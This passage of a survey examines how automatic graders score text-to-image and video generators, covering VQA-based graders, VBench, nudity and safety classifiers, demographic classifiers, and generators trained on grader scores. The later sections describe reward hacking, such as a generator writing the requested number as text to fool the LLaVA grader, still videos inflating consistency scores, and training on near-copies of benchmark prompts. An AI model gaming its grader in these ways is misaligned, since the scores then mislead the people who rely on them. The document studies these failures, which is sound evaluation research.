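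Ross and colleagues then changed one part of each grader at a time and measured how much the average score fell. When they replaced each image with a random one from the dataset, all four graders' scores dropped sharply, so the graders do use the image. But this is an easy test, because the random image usually has nothing to do with the prompt, and a grader that confuses four chairs with five could still pass it.

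Scrambling the words also lowered every score, though CLIPScore's fell least, as expected of a model that largely ignores word order. Replacing the VQA model with CLIP, which chose the answer option closest to the image, lowered the scores by about as much as scrambling the words did.

In the last test, the language model Flan-T5 answered the questions without seeing any image and scored only slightly below the VQA model. A grader can therefore reach most of a typical score by guessing, so a score of 80% is not evidence that it checked the picture. A difference between two generators on the same questions can be, because a language model that doesn't see the image must give the same answers for every picture made from a given prompt, and all generators would tie. For this reason, Ross and colleagues go too far when they suggest that the visual part "may not be strictly necessary".

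### How the annotation form changes the human labels

All of these graders are supposed to reproduce human judgments, but the judgments depend on how researchers ask for them. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 100,000 judgments of images that four generators made from about 2,000 prompts. Depending on which of four forms they were given, annotators rated an image from 1 to 5, marked which words of the prompt it matched, answered DSG's yes-no questions about it, or compared two images side by side.

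Half of the prompts came from existing collections. On that half, the average results, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, were as follows.

| | Words marked | Rating from 1 to 5 | Yes-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Muse | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Imagen | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 came a close second on the first two forms and last on the third. It was ahead of Imagen when people marked words or gave ratings, but Imagen was ahead when they answered questions or compared images side by side. These differences were statistically significant. On the other half of the prompts, written mostly by a language model to cover particular skills such as counting and colour, Imagen was ahead on all four forms.

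Some of the disagreement came from prompts that are hard to judge. One asked for a bottle of Irn-Bru, which an annotator has to know is a Scottish soft drink, and another for "a futuristic sculpture". Annotators agreed least on Stable Diffusion 1.5's images for prompts from existing collections, where agreement was 0.36 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). It was at least 0.56 for every other combination of generator, prompt set and single-image form. When Wiles and colleagues kept only the prompts on which annotators mostly agreed, the four forms gave the same order of generators for the skill-based half but still differed in places on the other half. This filtering makes the labels more consistent, but it removes harder prompts that real users might write.

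Poorly written questions can also make the human labels wrong. For "a bridge with no cars on it", all four generators drew a bridge without cars, and people marked nearly every word as correct. But the question writer had misread the negation and asked whether there were cars, so three of the four images scored only 0.5 when people truthfully answered no. A grader that used the same questions could agree closely with these labels and still misjudge the images.

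The ranking of the graders also depended on whether the test used ratings or side-by-side comparisons. The next table shows each grader's Spearman correlation with the 1-to-5 ratings and how often it agreed with people in side-by-side comparisons.

| | Existing prompts: ratings | Existing prompts: side by side | Skill-based prompts: ratings | Skill-based prompts: side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
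| CLIP | 0.16 | 54.4% | 0.18 | 67.2% |
| TIFA with PaLI | 0.34 | 41.7% | 0.32 | 53.2% |
| DSG with PaLI | 0.47 | 49.6% | 0.45 | 58.1% |
| Gecko with PaLI | 0.55 | 62.1% | 0.52 | 74.6% |
| VQAScore with Gemini Flash | 0.54 | 73.1% | 0.57 | 76.5% |

CLIP had the weakest correlation with the ratings but beat TIFA and DSG at choosing between two images. This helps explain why CLIPScore did well on T2IScoreScore and badly in the studies by TIFA's and DSG's developers. CLIPScores tend to be higher for some prompts than for others, regardless of image quality. That weakens the correlation across many prompts, but it cancels out when both images belong to the same prompt, as they do in T2IScoreScore and in side-by-side comparisons. TIFA and DSG are weaker at comparing two images for the same prompt because their plain answers often leave the images tied.

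CLIP had an advantage on pairs but was not good at ranking generators. When Wiles and colleagues used the graders to decide which of two generators was significantly better, CLIP sometimes picked the worse one. None of the other graders did, though some missed real differences.

The Gecko grader is a modified TIFA. It makes sure each key word in the prompt gets a question, uses the VQA model's probabilities instead of its plain answers, and drops questions that don't follow from the prompt. On the existing prompts, these changes raised the linear correlation with ratings from 0.32 to 0.51, and dropping bad questions gave the largest single gain. The VQA model stayed the same, so a good part of TIFA's weakness came from how it wrote questions and used the answers, not from poor vision.

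### Repeating the tests with newer models

The 2024 tests used old VQA models, mostly from 2023, so their results may not hold for newer ones. Chen, Ross and colleagues, including three of the researchers behind the ablations, ran newer models on TIFA's 800 images in *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (2025). Qwen3-VL-32B reached a correlation with human ratings of 0.66 when it wrote and answered its own questions, and 0.75 when it judged the whole prompt at once, compared with 0.57 for DSG with PaLI. The improvement is real, but this is again a correlation across prompts, the kind of test on which CLIPScore had always done badly.

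In *CROC*, Leiter, Asano and colleagues (2025) compared images within a single prompt, as T2IScoreScore does. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a red ring finger" and "a red thumb", generated 100 images for each prompt, and manually removed those that did not fit. A grader then had to score an image that fit a prompt above one made for the other prompt. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, CLIPScore and four other graders averaged at most 0.4 (70% correct), while VQAScore averaged at least 0.7 (85% correct). VQAScore did better still with GPT-4o as its VQA model.

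The rough parity that Saxon and colleagues found does not extend to the best later graders, though it may still hold for some older question-based ones. The weak group in Leiter and colleagues' test included T2I-CompBench's BLIP grader, which tended to prefer the wrong image or prompt when the difference was in position. In a larger collection without human checks, graders that compare image and text vectors still came first in 5 of 12 settings, but some of the apparent grader errors there may be the generators' mistakes.

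*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 graders on 2,400 images from older generators. CLIPScore was not the best in any of eight categories, but on positions such as left and right it correlated better with human judgments (0.37) than TIFA (0.31) or DSG (0.33). Long prompts limit CLIPScore because CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). *TIT-Score* (2025) found that CLIPScore's choices on long prompts were not reliably better than chance.

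Kasaei and colleagues also found that question-based scores cluster near the maximum, so they do little to separate good images from slightly flawed ones. Much newer models have a similar problem. For *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues took good images for 750 prompts and used an image editor to add one fault to a copy of each, such as a blue car where the prompt asked for a red one or a misspelt shop sign. People checked that each fault was subtle but deserved a lower score.

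The graders were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5, and in some settings they failed to penalise more than half of the faults. More reasoning did not consistently help. Sometimes a grader described the fault in its explanation but left the score unchanged, so poor vision cannot be the only cause. The graders did better when they chose between the two images, which again suggests that comparing images for one prompt is easier than scoring one on its own.

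Improvement has also been uneven across types of error. *SVG-Score* (2026) altered captions of vector drawings and found that Qwen3-VL-8B usually detected changes in colour, number and position when the drawings were in colour. When the drawings were black and white, the model's scores barely moved for many changes in number and position.

Some newer VQA models are still biased towards "yes". *VaPR* (2025) tested versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL on pairs of questions and images designed to expose the bias, and all three favoured "yes". Further training on preferred and rejected answers reduced the bias and in some cases reversed it. A grader built on a model biased towards "no" would produce more false rejects instead. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) also measures the bias, by comparing how often a model answers "yes" with how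 often "yes" is correct, but it tests only older models from the LLaVA family.

Whether newer models can answer without the image depends heavily on the questions. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), openly available models answered 40% to 69% of a set of ordinary questions correctly with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five recent models answered correctly without the image on 46% of 4,751 questions. The 46% is less bad than it sounds, because nearly half of the questions were multiple choice and only one of the five models had to be right. Five models guessing independently among four options would produce at least one right answer 76% of the time.

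Neither study used TIFA's or DSG's questions. The expected answer to those is almost always "yes", so they are much easier to guess, and a better VQA model would not make them harder to guess. Ross and colleagues proposed having the question writer also produce questions whose correct answer is "no", so that a model that always answers "yes" would lose points.

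## 2022 to 2025: detectors grade video, unsafe content and demographic balance

The graders described so far judge whether an image matches its prompt, and a wrong verdict raises or lowers the generator's score by a point. From 2022, researchers also used detectors and classifiers to score videos, to check generated images for nudity and violence, and to count the women or dark-skinned people in them. The same error rate has different effects in each case. It can raise the score of a video generator that avoids movement, or make an unsafe image generator look harmless.

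### VBench's sixteen scores for video

A video can have faults that a single picture cannot, such as a dog that changes breed halfway through or a wall that flickers. *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) divided video quality into 16 dimensions and gave each one its own grader and set of about 100 prompts. The last column of the table shows how closely each grader agreed with people.

| Dimension | How the grader works | Correlation with people |
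|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | Compares frames using vectors from DINO, an image model | 96.5% |
| Background consistency | Compares frames using CLIP's image vectors | 94.8% |
| Temporal flickering | Measures pixel changes between frames of scenes meant to be still | 88.7% |
| Motion smoothness | Drops every second frame, has another model redraw it, and measures the difference | 99.8% |
| Dynamic degree | Estimates how far pixels move, using the optical-flow model RAFT | 82.1% |
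| Aesthetic quality | Rates the beauty of each frame with a trained predictor | 98.7% |
| Imaging quality | Looks for blur, noise and over-exposure with a trained predictor | 92.2% |
| Object class | Looks for the object with GRiT, a detector that also writes captions | 80.4% |
| Multiple objects | Requires GRiT to find all the objects in the same frame | 99.0% |
| Human action | Names the action with UMT, a classifier of human actions | 89.2% |
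| Colour | Checks whether GRiT's caption gives the right colour | 60.7% |
| Spatial relationship | Applies a rule like T2I-CompBench's to GRiT's boxes | 97.6% |
| Scene | Captions the frames and looks for the requested scene | 94.1% |
| Appearance style | Compares frames with a description of the style, using CLIP | 99.7% |
| Temporal style | Compares the clip with a phrase such as "zoom in", using ViCLIP, a video relative of CLIP | 97.5% |
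| Overall consistency | Compares the clip with the whole prompt, using ViCLIP | 93.3% |

To get these correlations, Huang and colleagues made videos with four generators and asked people to choose the better of two videos, considering only one dimension. A generator's win ratio is the share of its comparisons that it won, with a tie counting as half a win. The researchers calculated a second win ratio for each generator from the grader's scores and correlated the two ratios across the four generators.

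With only four generators, one can determine the correlation. On temporal style, the grader gave CogVideo a win ratio of 0.1%, while people gave it 34.9%, and the two disagreed about which generator was best. The correlation is still 97.5%, because both put CogVideo far behind the other three. The paper calls its figures Spearman's correlations, but with four generators and no ties, Spearman's can only take values 0.2 apart, such as 0.8 or 1. The published win ratios give a figure like 99.8% only as an ordinary linear correlation, which is sensitive to the size of gaps like CogVideo's.

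The low figure for colour is also weak evidence, because both people and the grader gave all four generators win ratios between 47% and 53%, so there was hardly any difference to detect. The study compared generators rather than checking verdicts, so it reports no false-reject or false-accept rate for any of the 16 graders.

### Why a nearly still video scores well

The score for subject consistency is

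S = 1/(T − 1) × Σ ½(d₁·dₜ + dₜ₋₁·dₜ)

where T is the number of frames, dₜ is DINO's vector for frame t, scaled to length 1, and the sum runs from the second frame to the last. Each product is a cosine, so the formula compares every frame with the first one and with the one before it. If nothing moves, all the vectors are the same and the score is 100%. A frozen video also has a perfectly consistent background and no flicker, and a model can easily redraw its missing frames. A dog that runs and turns its head loses points even if it remains the same dog.

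The results fit this pattern. CogVideo made moving videos least often (42.2% of the time) and had the highest average score for subject consistency (92.2%), while VideoCrafter made them most often (89.7%) and had the lowest (86.2%). But people ranked CogVideo only third on subject consistency. The 96.5% correlation doesn't reflect this disagreement because it uses win ratios, which put LaVie first, instead of average scores.

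Agreement with people would not have removed the problem, because the annotators had instructions to judge only consistency, and a dog that never moves also looks perfectly consistent to a person.

Huang and colleagues knew that still scenes could get inflated scores in this way, so they added a measure called dynamic degree to expose them. It uses optical flow to average the largest 5% of pixel movements in each clip, classifies the clip as moving or static based on a threshold, and reports the share of clips that move. The check works only if readers look at both scores. It also gives full credit to any clip that passes the threshold, and because optical flow includes camera movement, a slow pan across a frozen scene could do well on both.

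### T2V-CompBench and VBench-2.0

In *T2V-CompBench*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts meant to prevent still videos. Each of the 1,400 prompts contains at least one active verb, and two of the seven categories require a change that a frozen video cannot show. For a leaf that wilts from green to brown, a VQA model compares each frame with "bright green leaf" and "brown leaf". The score is high only if the first frame matches "bright green leaf" and the last matches "brown leaf". For an object that should move left, the grader tracks points on the object and on the background, then subtracts the background's movement from the object's so that camera movement does not count as object movement.

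The human test covered 651 videos, each rated by three people. Sun and colleagues correlated the ratings with the scores of individual videos, which is a harder test than ranking four generators.

| Category | Grader | Its Spearman correlation | CLIPScore's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attributes | VQA model, six frames in a grid | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Actions | VQA model, six frames in a grid | 0.74 | 0.38 |
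| Position | Detector, with depth for "in front" and "behind" | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Interactions | VQA model, six frames in a grid | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Counts | Detector | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Direction of movement | Point tracking | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Changing attributes | VQA model, frame by frame | 0.51 | −0.01 |

The two categories that depend most on change over time are among the three with the weakest graders. The figures may also slightly overstate the graders' reliability, because Sun and colleagues used these same ratings to pick the best grader for each category.

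By 2025, the leading generators scored close to the maximum on many VBench dimensions. *VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the old dimensions with 18 new ones that test whether a video makes sense, including whether bodies have the right parts, whether ice melts as it should, and whether events follow the prompt's order. Most of the graders are VQA models, or models that caption the video so that a language model can compare the caption with the prompt. For a prompt about a person eating a hamburger, a video passes only if the VQA model finds, among other things, that the hamburger got smaller.

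Zheng and colleagues correct for stillness in one dimension, which tests whether a scene keeps its shape as the camera moves. The grader matches small features, such as corners, from frame to frame, and a nearly still video produces abnormally many matches. They therefore discard any video with too little movement and multiply the matching score by the camera's speed. Stillness still helps on the test of a person's identity, which compares the face in each frame with the face in the first, so a frozen face gets full marks.

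The grader's rules cause some false accepts. For a dog that starts on the right of an apple and moves to the left, the grader checks the two positions but not the movement, so a video with two dogs, one on each side, can pass. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work.

They validated the graders as VBench's developers had, by correlating the graders' win ratios for four generators with those from human judgments. On the nine dimensions for human figures, creativity and physics, the correlations ran from 81.7% to 99.5%. The correlation for anatomy was 95.5%, although the grader ranked HunyuanVideo first and people ranked it third, with Sora first. Both put CogVideoX-1.5 far behind, which is enough to produce a high linear correlation, but Spearman's rank correlation for the same four generators is only 0.4. The anatomy grader had also been trained on hand-labelled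 frames from HunyuanVideo's videos.

### Nudity detectors and harmful-image classifiers

In a safety test, an image passes if the grader does not flag it. A false accept is therefore an unsafe image that the grader misses, and a false reject is a harmless image that it flags. Misses matter more here than in a test of counting or colour, because they make a generator look safer than it is.

I2P is a standard test made up of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) introduced it, generating ten images per prompt and counting an image as inappropriate if either of two graders flagged it. The graders were NudeNet, a detector that draws boxes around body parts, and Q16, a CLIP-based classifier trained on photographs that people had rated on moral grounds. Q16 was poor at recognising explicit nudity because its training photographs contained little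 or none, so the test needed both graders.

Researchers use I2P prompts to compare ways of removing a concept, such as nudity, from a generator. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) retrained Stable Diffusion to avoid nudity, generated one image for each I2P prompt, and reported how far the number of NudeNet detections fell. Researchers still rank methods by these counts. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports 646 detections for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, between 18 and 23 for recent competitors, and 15 for its own method. With counts this low, a few detector errors can change which method ranks first.

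The total also depends on which body parts count. *ScaleErasure* (2026) lists detections by body part, and armpits make up 485 of the base generator's 1,042. The next table groups the counts for some of the methods the paper compares. The last column includes only the four classes that another benchmark, Ring-A-Bell, treats as nudity.

| | All detections | Armpits, bellies and feet | Female breasts, genitalia and anus |
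|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 1,042 | 711 | 286 |
| SLD-medium | 744 | 519 | 186 |
| UCE | 646 | 288 | 326 |
| ScaleErasure | 182 | 135 | 36 |

UCE removes more nudity than SLD-medium by the total count, but when only explicit nudity is counted, it does worse than both SLD-medium and no erasure at all. ScaleErasure ranks first on both counts. Anyone choosing between UCE and SLD-medium to reduce explicit nudity would pick the wrong method if they relied on the total.

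Confidence thresholds also vary. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses 0.45 for some experiments and 0.6 for others, to match the earlier work it compares against. Rates can therefore be compared fairly within each table, but not across tables with different thresholds. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) raises the threshold to 0.8 because NudeNet flags too many harmless images at lower settings, though raising it also makes NudeNet miss more unsafe images.

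### How often the safety graders are wrong

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) is the largest audit here. Three of the researchers labelled about 10,000 images, some photographs and some made by generators, as safe or unsafe. They agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.47), so part of any grader's apparent error comes from disagreement about what is unsafe.

F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect grader scores 1. On sexual content, NudeNet scored 0.650 for photographs and 0.596 for generated images. The filter that comes with Stable Diffusion scored 0.833 for photographs and 0.727 for generated images. F1 counts both missed unsafe images and safe images wrongly flagged, so these figures don't show how many unsafe images got through.

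For hateful images, Qu and colleagues report misses and false alarms separately. Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful images and flagged 16.6% of the safe ones. GPT-4V missed 14.4% of the hateful images but flagged 42.5% of the safe ones. These rates cover photographs and generated images together.

If Q16's rates held for a given generator, it would flag 69.4% of the hateful images and 16.6% of the rest. If 5% of the generator's images were hateful, Q16 would flag 19.2% of all its images (0.05 × 0.694 + 0.95 × 0.166). If the generator were then repaired so that it produced no hateful images, Q16 would still flag 16.6%. The repair would look like a small improvement because most of the flagged images were harmless even before it. False rejects can therefore hide progress when the thing being measured is rare, and misses leave some harmful images uncounted.

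Qu and colleagues found that many of the missed images showed nudity in an artistic style. To test this, they applied an oil-painting style at increasing strengths to photographs that the graders had classified correctly, and the graders generally got worse as the style got stronger. The test was small, with 17 originals and 153 altered versions, including some rearranged into grids, but it suggests that a benchmark could overrate an erasure method that changes the style of images. Suppose two methods each leave 100 nude images, but the first leaves only photographs and the second leaves only paintings because it also shifts the generator's style. If the detector misses 10% of nude photographs and 40% of nude paintings (invented rates), it flags 90 images from the first method and 60 from the second, so the second appears to leave a third less nudity when both leave the same amount.

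*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports a manual check of 1,800 items that a detector found in generated images chosen for their obvious nudity. The detector's overall accuracy was between 68% and 73.3%, and its miss rate on images from Stable Diffusion was 11.9%. Because the images were chosen to be easy, the miss rate on ordinary output is probably higher.

NudeNet also flags images that contain no nudity, so some of the residual nudity in published tables may not be nudity. *TEA* (2026) graded the same images from the generator FLUX.1-dev with NudeNet and with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that applies a written safety policy. On one set of adversarial prompts, NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the images and LlavaGuard flagged 11.5%. After erasure, the images that NudeNet still flagged included clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. The gap between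 the two graders is not NudeNet's false-reject rate, because LlavaGuard also makes mistakes and uses a narrower definition. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, switched to a grader based on LlavaGuard after seeing NudeNet flag censored and non-explicit images.

A few papers check their automatic scores against human labels. For *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), five annotators judged 20,000 images from ten methods, and their totals favoured the paper's own method, as the automatic scores had. This is good evidence for that ranking but weaker evidence that individual verdicts are correct, because misses and false rejects can cancel out in a total.

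Even with an error-free detector, a generator that answered every risky prompt with grey noise would have a flag rate of zero. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* notes that a low flag rate doesn't establish that the image still shows the scene in the prompt. As with still videos, a generator can score better by doing less, so the flag rate needs a second score alongside it.

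### Classifiers of perceived gender and skin tone

To measure demographic balance, a researcher gives a generator a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" many times and uses a classifier to sort the people in the images by apparent gender, age, race or skin tone. The researcher then compares each group's share with a target, often an equal split. Generated people have no actual gender or ancestry, so the classifier's labels can only be judged against what viewers perceive. *VBench++* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) brought such tests to video, along with scores for cultural fairness and safety.

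CLIP can sort images by gender by choosing whether "a photo of a woman" or "a photo of a man" is the closer match. *T2ISafety* (2025) instead trained a vision-language model called ImageGuard to classify demographics, and measured imbalance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the Inception Score also uses. ImageGuard had a higher kappa with human labels than CLIP on gender, age and race, and the gain was especially large on age.

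*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) measured how classifier errors affect estimates of a generator's demographic balance. It used a stand-in generator with a known balance, based on celebrity photographs. Classifier errors put the measured balance off by an average of 17.6% for the attribute "young" and 12.7% for "attractive". A statistical correction reduced these errors to 0.7% and 0.9%.

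Neither result gives the error rate for each group, such as how often a classifier mistakes a generated woman for a man, or dark skin for light. These rates matter most, but without an audit of them, this example has to use invented ones. Suppose a generator draws 500 women and 500 men, and a classifier labels 20% of the women as men but only 5% of the men as women.

| | Labelled women | Labelled men |
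|---|---|---|
| 500 women | 400 | 100 |
| 500 men | 25 | 475 |
| All 1,000 | 425 | 575 |

The generator is perfectly balanced, but the report would say 42.5% women and 57.5% men. The classifier has created a gap of 15 points.

The same errors can also hide a real imbalance. If w is the true share of women, the measured share is 0.80w + 0.05(1 − w), or 0.05 + 0.75w. This equals 50% when w is 60%, so a generator that draws 60% women would look perfectly balanced and score better than one that actually draws equal numbers of women and men.

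Errors distort the measured balance less when they are equally common in each group. If the classifier mislabelled 10% of each group, an even split would still measure as even, though a true share of 70% would measure as 66%. On the balanced set of 1,000 images, the first classifier labels 87.5% correctly and the second, with equal error rates, labels 90% correctly, but only the first makes the set appear unbalanced.

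The same calculation applies to skin tone, but there are more categories to confuse. Lighting makes classification harder because faces look darker in dim rooms. If a generator tends to place some professions in bright offices and others in shadow, the classifier's errors will differ between prompts as well as between groups.

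## 2023 to 2026: image generators are trained on the graders' scores

Researchers built these graders to evaluate image generators. From 2023, they also trained generators on the graders' scores, so the scores could rise for new reasons.

The formula for a reported score, r = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a, helps distinguish three reasons the score can rise after training. If a generator learns to draw more correct images for prompts of every kind, p rises and the gain is real. If it learns only the kind of sentence the benchmark uses, such as "a photo of a dog right of a bicycle", p rises on the benchmark but much less on the prompts people write. r can also rise with p unchanged if training changes the grader's error rates, m and a, on that generator's images.

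Training can raise a generator's score without making more of its images correct. Suppose 70% of the images are correct both before and after training, and the grader starts with a false-reject rate of 20% and a false-accept rate of 10%. The starting score is 59%. If the generator learns to make a kind of incorrect image that the grader tends to pass, and the false-accept rate climbs to 40%, the score rises to 68%. If the generator instead starts placing objects on plain backgrounds, where a detector misses fewer of them, the false-reject rate might drop to 5%, which would raise the score to 69.5%.

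Reward hacking usually means raising the training score without doing the intended task better. Some researchers use the term only when image quality or variety falls as the score rises.

### How a score trains a generator

Most of these generators start from random noise and remove it in a series of steps. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the generator draws a group of images for one prompt, each from different noise, and the grader scores them. The score is called the reward. The training program then works out how each image compares with its group:

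advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The training program adjusts the generator so that the steps that produced images with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely, then moves on to new prompts. If the grader passes two images out of four, those two get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1. The program uses only the scores, so it rewards a wrongly accepted image as much as a correct one. If every image in the group gets the same score, the group's scores don't change the generator.

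*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a grader's scores. Some of the prompts asked for animals doing human things, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The VQA model LLaVA described each image, and the reward measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description covered. The images came to match their prompts much better. The original generator had never got the dolphin right, so that prompt alone would have given it nothing to learn from. But progress on other prompts carried over to the dolphin, and to animals and activities that were not in the training prompts.

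Nearly all the images became more cartoon-like during training, although the reward did not specify a cartoon style. Black and colleagues suggest that pictures of animals doing such things are usually cartoons, or that LLaVA recognises simple cartoons more easily. If the second explanation is right, part of the gain came from LLaVA wrongly rejecting fewer images.

Training went worse with prompts that asked for a number of animals. The generator learned to write the number into the picture instead of drawing that many. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA was vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which writing in an image overrides what the image shows. The spelling only had to be close enough for LLaVA to read the requested number.

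Black and colleagues knew of no general way to prevent this. They looked through saved versions of each generator and kept the last one before it began to deteriorate. In a separate experiment, they trained on scores from ImageReward, a model that predicts which images people will prefer, and checked the results with another model that rates beauty. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the beauty score was falling by the time ImageReward had scored 25,000 images.

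### Training on GenEval's detector

A detector that boxes turtles would not count the word "six" as six of them. This is much of the appeal of using GenEval's detector and fixed rules as the reward, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, did with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They call such a reward verifiable, a term also used for training language models on problems whose answers a program can check. For counting, the reward is

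r = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref

where N_gen is the number of objects the detector finds and N_ref is the number in the prompt. If the prompt asks for four dogs, an image with four earns 1, and one with three or five earns 0.75. This partial credit lets the generator learn from a group in which no image is fully right. For colour and position, an image earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for getting the colour or position right too.

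Liu and colleagues made the training prompts with GenEval's own template scripts. They removed every prompt that also appears in the test, including those that differ from a test prompt only in the order of two objects. About 41% of the training prompts were about position and 29% were about counting, because the original generator was weak at both.

The next table gives the GenEval scores before and after training. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which the generator trained on 60 kinds of object and had to draw 20 others.

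| | GenEval: before | GenEval: after | New objects: before | New objects: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 98% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Two objects | 78% | 99% | 73% | 94% |
| Counting | 50% | 95% | 53% | 86% |
| Colours | 81% | 92% | 87% | 97% |
| Position | 24% | 99% | 26% | 84% |
| Attribute binding | 52% | 86% | 47% | 77% |
| Overall | 63% | 95% | 64% | 90% |

GPT-4o, OpenAI's much larger commercial model, scored 84% in the same comparison.

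A good part of the gain is probably real. It held up on new objects, and a generator trained to draw two, three or four objects got better at drawing five or six (from 13% to 48%). The gain also appeared on T2I-CompBench++, which uses other graders and quite different prompts. There, the score for positions such as left and right rose from 0.28 to 0.54, and the score for counting rose from 0.59 to 0.68. Only the score for texture fell, by a small amount.

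Position scores improved far more on GenEval, though, from 24% to 99%. The two benchmarks score images differently, so the gap between the gains doesn't measure template fitting, but template fitting would produce a similar gap. Removing the test prompts from the training set prevents the generator from memorising them, but the generator is still trained on their form because every training prompt shares it. The test with new objects has the same limitation and also uses the same detector.

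The grader's error rates also appear to have changed. In GenEval's human study, IF-XL scored 61% from the grader and 72% from people, so the grader must have rejected at least 15% of the correct images. At that rate, even a perfect generator would score no more than 85%. A score of 95% is possible only if the grader rejects a smaller share of correct images from the trained generator than it did from IF-XL. Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a newer model and may draw clearer objects, but the reward also favours images whose objects are easy to detect. Separating the two effects would require human labels on images from before and after training.

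### A penalty for moving away from the original model

Liu and colleagues report "very little reward hacking", meaning that the reward rose without a noticeable loss of image quality or variety. This claim does not cover whether the detector judged the images correctly.

It also depends on a penalty. Instead of the reward alone, training maximises

reward − β × D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained generator and the original, and β sets how heavily it counts (0.04 for GenEval). At each step, D grows with the square of the difference between what the two models predict. A change that earns little reward is therefore not worth making if it takes the generator far from where it started.

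Liu and colleagues also trained without the penalty to see what it does. They measured image quality on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to GenEval. DeQA rates technical quality, such as distortion and damaged texture. The aesthetic score predicts beauty, and the last three models predict which images people will prefer.

| | Original generator | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
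|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 63% | 95% | 95% |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.39 | 4.93 | 5.25 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 21.16 | 22.37 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 2.94 | 3.51 |

GenEval gave the same score to a generator that had kept its image quality and one that had lost much of it, so a developer who looked only at GenEval would have no reason to prefer the first.

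The same thing happened when the reward came from an OCR model that checked the text on signs. Without the penalty, accuracy was 93% instead of 92%, but DeQA was 3.66 instead of 4.06. When PickScore was the reward, quality held up without the penalty but variety collapsed, so that different starting noise led to nearly identical pictures.

The figures for the penalised generator are good, but they come from DrawBench prompts. The generator was trained on prompts like GenEval's, and the figures would not show damage limited to those. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that reward hacking still occurs for some prompts.

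Liu and colleagues found that training with the penalty took longer but reached the same score with image quality intact. Black and colleagues had doubted that penalties were worth using, citing evidence from language models that they might do no more than stopping training early.

Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, repeated the GenEval runs and got 95% without the penalty and 97% with it. They too report that leaving out the penalty caused serious degradation or collapse, and they list reward hacking among the unsolved problems.

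Wang and Yu mainly studied a different flaw. Flow-GRPO adds randomness when it generates training images, which leaves visible grain in the images the grader scores. Removing the grain raised the final reward when the grader was PickScore (from 23.90 to 24.25 with the generator FLUX.1-dev), but with GenEval's detector the final score was 97% either way. Wang and Yu point out that GenEval scores were already close to the maximum. The result would also be consistent with a detector whose scores are barely affected by grain.

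### Near-copies of GenEval's prompts in a training set

A generator can fit a benchmark's templates without being trained on the benchmark grader's scores. Developers use BLIP3o-60k, a set of GPT-4o images paired with their prompts, for supervised training, in which the generator learns to reproduce the images. *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* (Xie, Darrell and colleagues, 2025) reports in an appendix that about 7,000 of the pairs nearly duplicate GenEval's templates.

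Harmon, a generator with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 72.9% on GenEval before this training. It scored 84.95% after training on the full set and 80.88% after training on the set without the near-copies, so about a third of the gain had depended on them. On DPG-Bench, which uses much longer prompts, it scored 85.19 with the near-copies and 85.24 without them.

Some of the lost four points may have been real skill, since the 7,000 images presumably showed many correct counts and positions that a generator can learn from. But whatever it learned did not help with long prompts, and Xie and colleagues reasonably describe the effect as tuning to a benchmark. Their own training method has the generator rebuild images without captions. It lost only 0.45 points when they removed the near-copies, as expected if the leak was mostly in the wording.

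In Flow-GRPO, every GenEval training prompt came from GenEval's own templates. Liu and colleagues disclose this, but a leaderboard lists their 95% in the same column as GPT-4o's 84% without noting the difference in training. OpenAI is not known to have trained GPT-4o on those templates.

### Malformed objects that graders do not notice

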